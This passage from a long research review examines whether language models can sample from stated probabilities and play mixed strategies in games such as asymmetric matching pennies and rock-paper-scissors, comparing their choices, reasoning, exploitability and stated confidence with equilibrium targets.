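With a continuous distribution, giving only values near the middle is the equivalent of always naming the likelier option. Zhao and colleagues measure this with the Wasserstein distance, the average distance the model's values would have to move to match the target. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a model that answered 0 every time would score 0.80. Qwen3 32B scored 0.82 and Llama 4 Scout 0.83. GPT-4o did best, at 0.27. When Zhao and colleagues asked five models for body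 heights with a standard deviation of 10 cm, each model's answers also varied too little, with standard deviations ranging from 0.7 to 6.7 cm.

The lists passed more often on simple distributions. Across all 11 models, they passed 11 of 33 tests on the uniform, normal and 70/30 distributions, and 7 of 132 on the other 12. GPT-4o, the best model, passed on all three of the simplest distributions, none of the four in the middle group and three of the eight in the hardest. Its results do not fit the steady decline that Zhao and colleagues describe as distributions become more complex.

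Changing the temperature did not help much with independent calls. Zhao and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Gemma 3 on all 15 distributions at four temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2. One of these 120 combinations passed. At 1.2, some of GPT-4o's lists were too garbled to read.

They also stated targets as percentages, using US census figures. When the prompt asked for "female" with a probability of 50.5%, four of five models gave that answer in 97% to 100% of 1,000 separate calls. Yang and Zhang found the same jump, but here it occurred with an ordinary attribute and a gap of one percentage point between the options. The fifth model, DeepSeek V3.2, answered "female" in 48% of calls, and its difference from the target could be due to chance.

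DeepSeek's accurate result on one binary target is weak evidence of control, because it missed the other target, 70/30, by 0.12. Llama 4 Scout passed only the 70/30 target in independent calls, and on the other binary target it answered "female" in all 1,000 calls. So neither model reliably adjusted its answers to the probabilities in the prompt.

The results were again less regular with five ethnic groups instead of two genders. The target for "White" was 57.5%, but the two Llama models gave that answer in 94% and 96% of calls. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3 32B spread their answers over several groups but in the wrong proportions. Both answered "Black" in about 26% of calls, roughly twice the requested 12.6%.

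The rest of the prompt also affected the answers. Zhao and colleagues asked for gender, ethnicity, height and coat color together in a description for an image generator. The gender targets were unchanged, but GPT-OSS-120B's share of women fell from almost 100% to 79%, and Qwen3 32B's fell from 98% to 71%. GPT-4o, which they tested only on the combined request, described no Hispanic people in 1,000 calls, although the target was 20%.

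An explicit instruction did not remove the bias in quiz questions either. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write medical questions and distribute the correct answers evenly among A, B, C and D. GPT-OSS-120B put the correct answer at C in 55% of its questions and at A in fewer than 5%. DeepSeek V3.2 came closest to an even spread, but its shares still ranged from 17% to 37%.

### Inability, or a different reading of the instruction?

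The step-function response might occur because the model treats "choose J with probability 0.7" as a question whose best answer is J, rather than because it fails to randomize. Suppose a grader draws a letter from the 70/30 distribution and checks whether the model named the same one. A model that always answers J would match the grader 70% of the time, while one that mixes at 70/30 would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). People often mix in such guessing tasks even though it makes them less accurate, which is called probability matching, and Foster notes that Gemma does the opposite.

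Several results fit this reading. If a model picks the best answer, only which probability is larger affects its choice, which would explain why a change from 50% to 49% overrides a strong preference for "sun". At 50%, neither answer is better, so word and position preferences would break the tie, as they did in both studies. However, this reading cannot explain why some models rejected "0" when it was the most likely of three options, or why Nemotron's immediate answers favored a letter with a 1% target.

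The written reasoning is more direct evidence. Foster searched the replies to his task for three kinds of phrases and calculated the share of replies containing each kind.

| Model | Random draw or device | Inability to randomize | Outcome of an imagined draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42% | 45% | 8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99% | 0% | 36% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 5% | 65% |
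| Qwen3.8 27B | 69% | 68% | 16% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 100% | 88% | 82% |

Most of these models usually treated the task as a random draw in their reasoning. Many of Qwen's and Nemotron's replies contained a statement that the model could not draw randomly, and almost all of those then settled on the more likely letter. Gemma's replies more often described a pretend draw, such as a die roll and its result.

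Gemma's pretend draws were far from random. Foster counted at least 2,300 replies to unequal targets in which Gemma reported such a draw, and all of them chose the likelier letter. If the draws had followed the stated probabilities, about 400 of those replies would have chosen the less likely letter. The count is rough because Foster wrote the search rules after reading replies, and a phrase like "lands on" can also appear in a hypothetical. Still, a misunderstanding of the task would not produce this pattern, since Gemma attempted the draw in text.

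There is less evidence for the commercial models, because their providers return only summaries of the reasoning. Luna's summaries rarely mentioned randomness, so it may have been giving the answer it rated best. But when Foster offered a tool that returns random numbers, all six models, including Luna, used it in nearly every decision on this task. Offering the tool may have hinted that randomness was wanted, but the models' use of it shows that they could recognize the instruction as a request for a random choice.

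If misreading were the cause, a clearer prompt should fix the problem. The RNA-sequencing task described earlier, from *Failure to Mix*, comes close to testing this, because its prompt includes the goal that the final assignments, taken together, should mirror the true activity of the two genes. Always choosing the likelier gene defeats that goal, yet all five models almost always chose it after working out the correct 40/60 split. The prompt also required a single pick, which may have pushed them towards the likelier gene, but misunderstanding the goal cannot explain the result.

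## Play in games that reward unpredictability

In the tests described so far, the prompt either asked for a random pick or stated the probabilities. A game prompt usually gives only the rules and the prizes, so the player has to recognize that a predictable choice would lose, work out the right probabilities and follow them. Errors also have consequences in a game, because an opponent who learns a player's habits can win more.

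### Why a player's mix depends on the opponent's prizes

Foster used an asymmetric version of matching pennies that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt tested on people in 2001. Row chooses Top or Bottom, and Column chooses Left or Right. The table shows the prizes as multiples of a base amount, with Row's prize first.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
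| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Row gains by matching (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column gains by avoiding a match. The multiplier *k*, which is 2, 4 or 8, affects only Row's prize for Top and Left.

Suppose Row plays Top with probability *p*. Column earns an average of *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from Right. If *p* is above 1/2, Column earns more from Right and always plays it, so Row would do better with Bottom. If *p* is below 1/2, Column always plays Left, so Row would do better with Top. *p* must therefore equal 1/2 for neither player to have a reason to switch. Column's prizes don't depend on the multiplier *k*, so Row should play Top half the time at every *k*.

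Column's probability comes from Row's prizes in the same way. If Column plays Left with probability *q*, Row earns *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *kq* = 1, so Column should play Left with probability 1/*k*, which is 50%, 25% or 12.5% when *k* is 2, 4 or 8. A bigger prize for Top and Left makes Top more attractive to Row, and Column offsets this by playing Left less often.

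The game is a good test because its prediction is counterintuitive. When Row's prize rises, Column should change its behavior but Row should not. A player in Row's role who simply goes after the larger prize will change its behavior.

### Models go after their own larger prize

Foster's prompt describes a single simultaneous decision against "another participant" and lists both players' earnings for every outcome. It does not mention randomizing or tell the model to maximize its earnings. Foster used the same six models as in his test with stated probabilities. The table shows how often each model chose Top as Row and Left as Column when it reasoned before answering. Each figure is based on 1,440 replies for the three open-weight models (Gemma, Qwen and Nemotron) and 360 for the others.

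| Model | Top, *k* = 2 | Top, *k* = 4 | Top, *k* = 8 | Left, *k* = 2 | Left, *k* = 4 | Left, *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.7% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 49.7% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 49.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 47.8% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 48.9% | 63.9% | 98.9% | 51.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50.0% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 50.2% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
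| Qwen3.8 27B | 50.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% | 49.3% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 50.1% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 50.1% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

At *k* = 8, every model chose Top in at least 95% of replies, almost twice the equilibrium rate. People made the same error, with 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects choosing Top in the equivalent game. Multiplying every prize by ten changed no model's average share by more than 4.4 percentage points.

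When playing Column, most models (Gemma, Haiku, Qwen and Gemini) chose Left less often as *k* rose from 2 to 4, but barely changed between 4 and 8, although the equilibrium probability halves. Gemma's 14.7% and Haiku's 16.7% at *k* = 8 are poor evidence of control despite being close to the 12.5% target, because both models chose Left almost as often at *k* = 4, where the target was 25%. In both roles, all six models' choices differed significantly from the equilibrium probability at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8.

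### From a correct equilibrium to a single action

Most of the models stated the correct equilibrium in their written reasoning. Foster read 68 randomly drawn replies from the games with *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. The correct equilibrium appeared in all 16 of Gemma's replies, all 12 of Qwen's, and 17 of the 20 from Haiku as Column. Of the other three Haiku replies, two gave Haiku's own mix as one half and one left it unfinished. In all 48 of these replies, the model then gave a reason for choosing one action instead of randomizing. In one, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, continued "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

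Their reasons differed by role and action. As Row, Gemma either compared an estimate of Left's probability with 1/*k*, above which Top pays more, or noted that Top had the same minimum prize as Bottom and a larger maximum. Qwen usually treated Column's two actions as equally likely, which at *k* = 8 gives Top an average of 4.5 base prizes and Bottom 1.5. When the models played Column, replies that chose Right cited its larger equilibrium probability. This is the step-function response again, except that here the model had worked out the probabilities itself.

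Five of the Gemma replies that chose Left as Column reasoned that Row would respond perfectly to either action, so Column would earn $100 with both. They picked Left because it could lead to the highest combined earnings. But if Row could anticipate Column's strategy, Column would average $150 by playing the equilibrium mix, because Row could predict the probabilities but not the action drawn. The replies had calculated that mix correctly, but they mistakenly compared only the two pure strategies.

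Always choosing the same action can be rational, however. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, both of a player's actions earn the same on average. Row even earns more by favoring Top when Column chooses Left more than one time in *k*, as GPT-6 Luna did. Foster's prompt describes the game as a one-time decision and does not state that the opponent knows anything about the model. A model has a strong reason to mix when an opponent can observe its earlier choices or test it in advance.

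Gemini's predictions were inconsistent between roles. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would play Top for the large prize, so it chose Right. If Gemini played against itself at *k* = 8, Row would earn about 1.01 base prizes a game instead of the equilibrium average of 1.875. Economists describe such behavior with "level-*k*" models, in which a level-1 player assumes the opponent chooses at random and a level-2 player assumes the opponent is at level 1. (This *k* is unrelated to the prize multiplier.) Gemini's choices fit level 1 as Row and level 2 as Column.

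Gemini also sometimes recognized the experiment. At the $100 base prize, its reasoning summaries mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42% of Row replies at *k* = 4 and 27% at *k* = 8. Its choices may therefore resemble those of Goeree and Holt's human subjects partly because its training data described the experiment. The other models almost never mentioned either name, so there is no sign that recognition explains their similar choices.

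### Even splits that hide pure play

When the multiplier *k* is 2, the game is symmetric, so Foster's 12 versions of the prompt form pairs with identical text, and the action that counts as Top in one counts as Bottom in the other. Any model will therefore average about 50% in the *k* = 2 columns, whether or not it mixes. Gemma always chose the first-listed action as Row, and Qwen and Nemotron did the same in all but a few replies.

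The same thing can happen in asymmetric games. When Gemma answered without reasoning at *k* = 4 and a base prize of $100, it chose Top in 50% of its replies, the equilibrium rate for Row. But it chose Top in all 240 replies when Top was listed first and in none of the 240 when it was listed second. Nemotron's steady 47% as Column has a similar cause, since with reasoning on it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its Column replies.

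Labels can have the same effect as order. Without reasoning, Nemotron gave varying answers to the same prompt and chose each action about half the time overall. But it chose an action 48 percentage points more often when the prompt labeled it Z than when the prompt labeled it W, so an opponent who knew the labels could predict much of its play.

To detect hidden pure play, a tester has to count choices separately for each exact prompt. Foster did this for Gemma's Row decisions at *k* = 4 and *k* = 8, and for 65 of the 72 prompts, Gemma chose Top in all 40 replies. Raising the temperature helps little because Gemma still gives nearly the same answer every time to most prompts. When answering immediately, it gave the same answer at least 95% of the time on 201 of 216 game prompts at a temperature of 0.25, and on 152 at 1.5. Over that range, its share of Left at *k* = 8 rose from 28.1% to 31.7%,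 further from the equilibrium of 12.5%.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors has a better-known equilibrium, in which each player chooses each move one third of the time. If a win counts +1 and a loss −1, an opponent who always plays paper gains, on average, the player's share of rock minus their share of scissors. An opponent who always plays rock gains the share of scissors minus the share of paper.

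An opponent can sometimes gain more by exploiting the move a player avoids than by beating the player's favorite. Suppose a player chooses rock 55% of the time, scissors 45% and paper never. An opponent who always plays paper gains only 10 points per 100 games, but one who always plays rock gains 45, because the player never chooses paper to beat it.

In *Large Language Models Playing Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium Games*, Silva (2024) studied whether language models can find the equilibrium in games that reward unpredictability. According to Foster's summary, the models could state the equilibrium of both rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies but failed to play it.

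Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini (2024) play 100 single games under each of seven prompts. The last column of the table shows how much an opponent who always played paper would gain against the observed shares, in wins minus losses.

| Prompt | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain per 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rules | 79% | 13% | 9% | 70 |
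| Rules with points, rock first | 61% | 25% | 14% | 47 |
| Rules with points, paper first | 71% | 13% | 17% | 54 |
| Rules with points, scissors first | 80% | 14% | 7% | 73 |
| Reworded rules | 75% | 10% | 16% | 59 |
| Reworded rules, "randomly choose" | 90% | 7% | 4% | 86 |
| The same, plus advice that randomizing is optimal | 87% | 4% | 10% | 77 |

Telling the model to choose randomly made it more predictable, raising its share of rock from 75% to 90%. Adding that the best strategy was to randomize did not undo the change. The order of the moves had some effect, but the model still chose rock much more often than the other moves, whichever move came first.

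Vidler and Walsh also had the copies play 100 rounds in a row with a record of all earlier moves. Averaged over the prompts, the shares were closer to even, at 40% rock, 43% paper and 17% scissors. They differed widely between prompts, though, and one prompt produced 76% paper. The averages also don't show whether the record of earlier moves made the next one easier to guess. In games of 1,000 rounds, scissors fell to between 1% and 13%, depending on the prompt.

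Ties became more common in one of these long games. Vidler and Walsh interpret this as a possible sign of loss aversion, with each player preferring a tie to the risk of losing. A shared preference for rock is a simpler explanation. In the last 900 rounds of that game, the copies chose rock 89% of the time and paper 11%. Two players choosing independently at those rates would tie in about 80% of rounds, and the copies tied in 81%.

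*The Illusion of Randomness* (Guo, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models from early 2025 or before, with 100 separate conversations for each. The prompt told the model to reason about the equilibrium and then choose one move based on that reasoning. Every model correctly stated that each move should have a probability of one third. The median total variation distance (TV) between that distribution and the moves they chose was 0.30, while a perfect sampler would average about 0.06 with this many draws.

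Because the target is uniform, a TV above one third means the model chose exactly one move more than a third of the time, and that move's share is the TV plus one third. Qwen 2.5 Max had a TV of 0.667, so it made the same move all 100 times. Gemini 1.5 Pro, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made their most common move 97 to 99 times, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 73 times. GPT-4 Turbo came closest to the equilibrium, with a TV of 0.107. A perfect sampler would have a TV at least that high about one time in 20.

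More capable models did not do better. GPT-3.5 had a TV of 0.217, compared with 0.637 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Llama 3.1 was closer to uniform with 8 billion parameters than with 405 billion. Guo and colleagues report that the errors persisted at every temperature they tried, and in matching pennies and Morra, a finger-guessing game.

Eleven of the 20 models preferred rock in all six possible orders of the three moves. Word frequency in the training text, one suggested cause, would instead favor paper. In Dolma, a large public collection of such text, "paper" appears 274 million times, "rock" 114 million and "scissors" 5 million. Associations with strength could favor rock, and Guo and colleagues note that human players also mildly prefer it.

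Replacing the names of the moves with meaningless ten-letter strings did not make the choices even. They now depended mainly on position. In a version with seven options, each should have had a probability of 14%, but o1 chose the first in 71% of games and DeepSeek-R1 in 73%. DeepSeek-V3 chose the fourth most often (45%), and GPT-4o the third (31%).

GPT-4.5 tended to choose the move that beats the one listed first, playing paper about 70% of the time when rock came first and rock about 75% of the time when scissors came first. Its replies suggest that it took the first-listed move as the opponent's likely choice. Like Gemini in matching pennies, it was trying to predict the opponent, although the equilibrium requires its own play to be unpredictable.

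In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025), the opponent in this game knew the model's move probabilities, and post-trained models became more deterministic in some rounds than base models did in any round. Misaki and Akiba report that, in the same game, a model defended itself against a strong opponent when it first wrote a random string and used it to select its moves.

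### How much an opponent can gain

Exploitability is how much more than the equilibrium payoff an opponent can earn by responding optimally to a player's actual probabilities. It measures how much an error hurts the player more directly than TV does. To estimate it, Foster randomly split the replies to each prompt into two halves. He used one half to find the opponent's best single action and the other to calculate what that action would earn, so that chance patterns in the replies would not inflate the estimate.

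Averaged over both roles and all three multipliers, the opponent earned 16% more than its equilibrium payoff against Gemini, 22% to 26% more against Qwen, Luna, Gemma and Haiku, and 56% more against Nemotron. The gain against Nemotron was so large because, as Column, Nemotron nearly always chose Left when the prompt listed Left first. Row can then collect the largest prize in the game almost every time. At *k* = 8, that prize is eight base prizes, compared with an equilibrium average of 1.875. This pattern is not visible in the overall share of Left, which was 46.9%.

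Each commercial model answered every prompt ten times, and the opponent learned from half of those replies, so it had only five past choices per prompt. That was enough because most of the models' choices were nearly the same every time.

In the server patrol described earlier, an attacker does best by targeting the least inspected server, and succeeds at a rate of 1 − min(*p*), where min(*p*) is that server's share of inspections. This rate would be 75% against a uniform patrol, 96.6% against the best of the three Gemini models that Gu and colleagues tested, and about 99.9% against the other two.

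Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show how exploitability can differ from TV. It inspected server C 70% of the time and server B 30% of the time, which made its individual choices fairly hard to predict. Its TV from uniform was about 0.50 out of a possible 0.75. Yet its exploitability was almost as high as if it had inspected the same server every time, because the attacker needs only one neglected server.

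An attacker without perfect knowledge would do nearly as well against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Servers A and D together received 0.3% of its inspections. After watching 20 inspections, an attacker would have a 94% chance of having seen neither server inspected. The attacker could then attack either one with a success rate of at least 99.8%. This assumes the patrol keeps running on the same prompt.

### Choosing the wrong mix and failing to carry out the right one

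Only some of the experiments distinguish between these two errors. The server patrol experiment tests only whether the model can follow a mixed strategy, because the prompt gives the correct distribution and the reason for it.

Guo and colleagues let each model work out the distribution and checked the probabilities it stated. All 20 models stated the right ones, so they knew the equilibrium. This doesn't prove that they tried to follow those probabilities and failed, because the prompt ended by asking for "an exact action" and never told them to draw one at random. A model could have treated the equilibrium as background and looked for a good move.

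Most of Vidler and Walsh's prompts cannot show whether the model didn't know the optimal strategy or failed to follow it, since the model answered with a single letter and gave no reasons. Only the prompt that stated the optimal strategy comes close to isolating a failure to follow it. Yang (2025) objects in *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* that earlier studies of this kind don't separate deciding to randomize from being able to generate randomness, and that Vidler and Walsh's design cannot show whether a model knows when randomizing is optimal.

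Choice frequencies alone have the same limitation in Foster's game, but he adds two other kinds of evidence. In the replies he read, models often identified the equilibrium mix but did not adopt it, which is an error in choosing a strategy. His task with stated probabilities shows that the same models could not have followed the mix even if they had adopted it, so correcting only one of these errors would not be enough. When Foster gave the models access to random numbers, Haiku played close to equilibrium, but Gemma rarely requested a number at the higher multipliers and kept choosing Top.

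### Comparison with human players

People are an imperfect standard for this kind of play. In the laboratory studies that Foster cites, a group's combined choices often come close to equilibrium, while individual players depart from it. Professional tennis players and soccer penalty takers, who play such games repeatedly for high stakes, come closer to equilibrium. A whole group can also miss the equilibrium by a wide margin, as when 96% of Goeree and Holt's subjects chose Top.

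People sometimes choose to randomize when given a way to do so. Foster mentions an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of subjects paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin choose between two lotteries.

Similar frequencies can have different consequences. Suppose half the people in a group always choose Top and the other half always choose Bottom. None of them is mixing, but an opponent who meets a stranger from the group cannot tell which option that person will choose. If a language model nearly always chooses Top, an opponent can find this out by running the same prompt beforehand and exploit it in the first real game.

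## Stated probabilities compared with how often models act on them

When a language model writes "A: 70%", the number could be a probability repeated from the prompt's instructions, a policy the model has worked out, its confidence that A is true, or its forecast of how often it will choose A. Whether the model's choices should match the number depends on which of these it is.

| What "A: 70%" describes | The statement is correct if | Should 70% of independent calls name A? |
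|---|---|---|
| The prompt's instruction | the prompt gave A a probability of 70% | Yes, if the prompt asks for a draw |
| A policy the model worked out | 70% is the right rate for the task | Yes |
| Confidence in an answer | answers with this stated confidence are true 70% of the time | No |
| A forecast of the model's own choices | the model names A in 70% of calls | Yes, by definition |

Jang and colleagues describe the mismatch as a split between what a model knows and what it does. That description fits some of these cases better than others. A model needs little knowledge to repeat an instruction, and a model that is 70% confident in an answer may have good reason to give it every time.

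### Repeating a target and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues compared ten prompts for GPT-4o (2024) on five targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice, an even split over the numbers 1 to 5, and two uneven distributions over five options. They used eight prompts to request one value per call, with 200 calls for each target, and the other two to request the whole distribution, either as a list of 20 values or as a set of probabilities. The table gives the total variation distance (TV) from the target.

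| Prompt | Fair coin | 70/30 choice | Mean of five targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for one value | 0.475 | 0.300 | 0.52 |
| Report of the model's past errors | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.47 |
| Apology for unclear instructions | 0.295 | 0.300 | 0.48 |
| The same errors, described in the third person | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
| Explicit warning about the bias | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.52 |
| Twenty example draws | 0.485 | 0.300 | 0.50 |
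| Silent step-by-step reasoning | 0.110 | 0.300 | 0.43 |
| Written sampling procedure | 0.435 | 0.300 | 0.48 |
| List of 20 values | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.03 |
| Set of probabilities | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.03 |

Seven of the eight single-value prompts left the error on the 70/30 choice at 0.300, the error of a model that always names the more likely option. The exception was the explicit warning, but it increased the error on both uneven five-option targets. Silent reasoning reduced the error on the fair coin but not on the 70/30 choice. No wording brought the answers close to the stated probabilities on both two-option targets.

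The small error measured for GPT-4o's stated probabilities probably comes entirely from random sampling. Jang and colleagues scored these probabilities by having an ordinary program draw 200 values from them. Even with exact probabilities, 200 draws would give an average TV of about 0.04 on these targets, slightly more than the 0.03 they measured.

The contrast also appeared in five other models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their lists had a TV of at most 0.05 on every target, but their single draws had a TV above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 combinations of model and target. GPT-5.4 had the lowest mean error for single draws, at 0.29, although its lists matched all five targets exactly.

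All these prompts contained the target, so a model could describe it by copying. A recognition test avoids this problem because the model has to judge data. In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on Llama 3.1 70B (2024). They used a Python program to simulate 100 flips of each of 11 coins, whose probabilities of showing 1 ranged from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points. They then showed the model each set of flips with each of the 11 probabilities and asked whether a coin with that probability had produced the flips.

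The model was good at rejecting the wrong coins and made a few errors on the right ones. Xiao and colleagues then had the model produce its own 100 flips for each coin, one per call, and judge them the same way. It often denied that these flips came from the coin it had been imitating, except for the two coins that always show the same face.

This drop does not mean that the model's judgment got worse, because the scoring counts "no" as an error even when it is the sensible verdict, as when the model's imitation of a 30% coin shows 1 in 45 of 100 flips. The model tended to attribute its own flips to coins with a higher probability of showing 1 than the coin it was imitating, which indicates that it had produced too many 1s. The prompt's wording contributed to this bias. Over 101 targets, the model's mean TV was 0.25 when the prompt mentioned only the probability of 1, and 0.12 with the best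 wording that gave both probabilities.

Recognition is also a limited test of knowledge, because a model can pass most of it by counting the ones and comparing their share with the stated probability. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the model may have rejected a fair coin for showing 48 ones instead of 50. If so, it made a statistical error, since the number of ones in 100 fair flips differs from 50 by at least two about three-quarters of the time.

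Arabi and colleagues tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (2024), on standard distributions such as the binomial and the Poisson. If stating a distribution's family and parameters counts as describing it, the model described 90% to 100% of the targets correctly across five families. Its draws were still far off, with a median excess TV (the error beyond chance) between 0.37 and 0.82 depending on the family.

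The prompts named the family and the parameters, so the model may again have copied these correct statements. When Arabi and colleagues asked the model to write out outcomes with their probabilities, it did badly, with a median total variation distance of 0.71. They tested this on other, less familiar families, so the model might still be able to write out a binomial distribution. But the result shows that a model can name a distribution's parameters without being able to give its probabilities.

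### Working out a policy without following it

In some tasks, the model has to calculate a probability that the prompt doesn't give. The clearest example is the gene-assignment task from *Failure to Mix*, described earlier, in which the model assigns an ambiguous piece of sequenced RNA, called a read, to gene A or gene B. Among the reads that fit only one gene, 1,000 belong to A and 1,500 to B, so the model should choose A with probability 40%.

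All five models that Yang and Zhang tested reached this conclusion in their reasoning and then almost never answered A. When Yang and Zhang changed the counts so that A became the more likely gene, the models answered A nearly every time, which is the same step-function response.

The error matters because a sequencing run contains many such reads. If a laboratory assigned 1,000 ambiguous reads in separate calls and all of them went to B, the totals would be 1,000 for A and 2,500 for B, and A's measured share would fall from 40% to 29%. Assigning each ambiguous read to A with probability 40% would keep A's share close to 40%.

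Yang and Zhang found the same gap between policy and answer in a version of matching pennies. The model plays the matcher, who wins or loses $1.50 after choosing heads and $1.00 after choosing tails. If the matcher plays heads with probability *p*, it earns on average 1.5*p* − (1 − *p*) = 2.5*p* − 1 dollars against heads and 1 − 2.5*p* dollars against tails. These averages are equal at *p* = 0.4, so the matcher should choose heads 40% of the time.

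The models could work out the correct strategy, but none followed it. As the correct probability changed, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 switched abruptly from one action to the other near one half. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 followed irregular curves that matched neither an abrupt switch nor the correct strategy. A correction that assumes an abrupt switch would therefore not suit every model.

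Changing the story could prevent the models from working out a mixed strategy at all. In a third task, the model runs a startup that chooses between a luxury and an affordable product, while a dominant rival tries to drive it out of the market by choosing the same product. The startup earns $10 million if it alone chooses luxury, $15 million if it alone chooses affordable, and nothing if the two match. Choosing luxury 60% of the time guarantees an average of $6 million whatever the rival does, because 0.6 × 10 and 0.4 × 15 are both 6.

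Yang and Zhang report that models were much less likely to consider this solution than in matching pennies, although the games are nearly identical. The models instead tried to guess the rival's thinking. In one reply, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose luxury because it reasoned that the rival would expect the startup to go for the $15 million. A rival who foresaw that reasoning would also choose luxury and leave the startup with nothing. The stated strategy and the action match here, so a test that only checked whether models do what they say would count the reply as a success.

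### Confidence in an answer and the rate of giving it

A model should not usually turn its confidence into a mixture of answers. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that many researchers have confused estimating a distribution with predicting. Estimating a distribution means giving every possible answer its correct probability, while predicting means returning the single answer most likely to be right.

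Take a question with two possible answers, where a model is 70% sure of A and 30% sure of B, and suppose that these confidences are accurate. If the model answers A with probability *q*, it will be right with probability

0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.4*q*

Expected accuracy increases with *q*, the probability of answering A, so the model does best by answering A every time. It would then be right 70% of the time, compared with 58% if it matched its answers to its confidence (*q* = 0.7). Over 1,000 such questions, matching would give 120 fewer correct answers on average. The percentages are the same as in the earlier example of matching a grader's draw.

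A model can be perfectly calibrated whether it always gives the more likely answer or mixes between answers. Suppose A is correct 70% of the time and B is correct the other 30%. A model that always answers A with 70% confidence is calibrated, and so is one that mixes the two, reporting 70% when it answers A and 30% when it answers B. Good calibration is therefore no reason to expect a model to give each answer at a rate that matches its stated confidence.

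Wagner and Abend set out two conditions under which the probabilities and frequencies would match. The model's estimate must be correct, and the model must sample its answer from that estimate instead of picking the best answer. A model that aims for accuracy has no reason to meet the second condition, so they call it a "category error" to treat a model's probability of giving an answer as its confidence in that answer. They recommend asking for the probability itself, because "70%" is then the accurate reply. Similarly, they propose that a model can report a random policy instead of sampling from it. They acknowledge that models' written probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

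By this argument, it is reasonable for a model to always give its best answer to a factual question. The argument does not apply when a model is told to choose A 70% of the time, because that instruction sets a frequency and there is no hidden fact to predict. It may still help explain why models fail to follow such instructions. Wagner and Abend suggest that prompts phrased as questions steer models towards prediction, where concentrating on one answer can be the best strategy. Models might do the same when a prompt asks for a random draw, but the paper is theoretical and does not test this.

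If models behaved as ideal predictors, they would give an answer with a higher probability than their stated confidence in it, such as 100% against 70%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found the opposite on a hard test. They gave five small open-weight models ten-option questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. For each answer, they recorded the probability of the chosen letter among the valid letters, then asked the model in a follow-up call for its confidence as a number. On average, the stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the letter's probability and 60 to 78 points higher than the model's accuracy.

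The table gives the calibration error of both measures. Karmakar and Chatterjee calculated it by grouping the answers by confidence and averaging the difference between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Error of letter probability | Error of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 15.7% | 0.497 | 0.783 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.9% | 0.315 | 0.673 |
| Phi-4-mini | 29.4% | 0.192 | 0.608 |
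| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.7% | 0.085 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 27.5% | 0.125 | 0.707 |

For Gemma, these figures imply an average stated confidence of about 94%, although it answered fewer than one question in six correctly. This mismatch is a real error, mainly in the stated confidence. Wagner and Abend's argument cannot explain it, because their argument concerns how often a model gives its best answer, not how much it overstates its confidence.

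On four easier benchmarks, the difference between the two calibration errors was usually close to zero, and sometimes the stated confidence was better calibrated. Therefore, no fixed rule converts a small model's stated confidence into the probability of its answer. With one wording of the questions, fewer than 5% of Mistral's replies on three of the five benchmarks contained a confidence number that a program could read.

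Stated confidence is still related to what models do. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They measured the probability of the chosen answer and the model's stated confidence, then asked the same questions with a fifth option of not answering. In all four models, stated confidence helped predict which questions the model would skip, even after accounting for the answer's probability.

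The relationship between confidence and answering resembled a threshold. Kumaran and colleagues modeled the chance of skipping a question as a curve that falls as confidence rises. A steeper curve is closer to a strict cutoff. A model that is 60% confident would always answer under a strict 50% cutoff and never answer under a strict 70% cutoff, so its answering rate would not match its confidence in either case.

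Confidence was a cause of this behavior in Gemma. Adding a pattern associated with high confidence to the model's internal activity made it skip fewer questions, and subtracting the pattern made it skip more. These results don't demonstrate mixing, because three of the four models always gave their top-scoring answer. The variation came from differences between questions, not from repeated draws on the same question.

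### Forecasting its own choices

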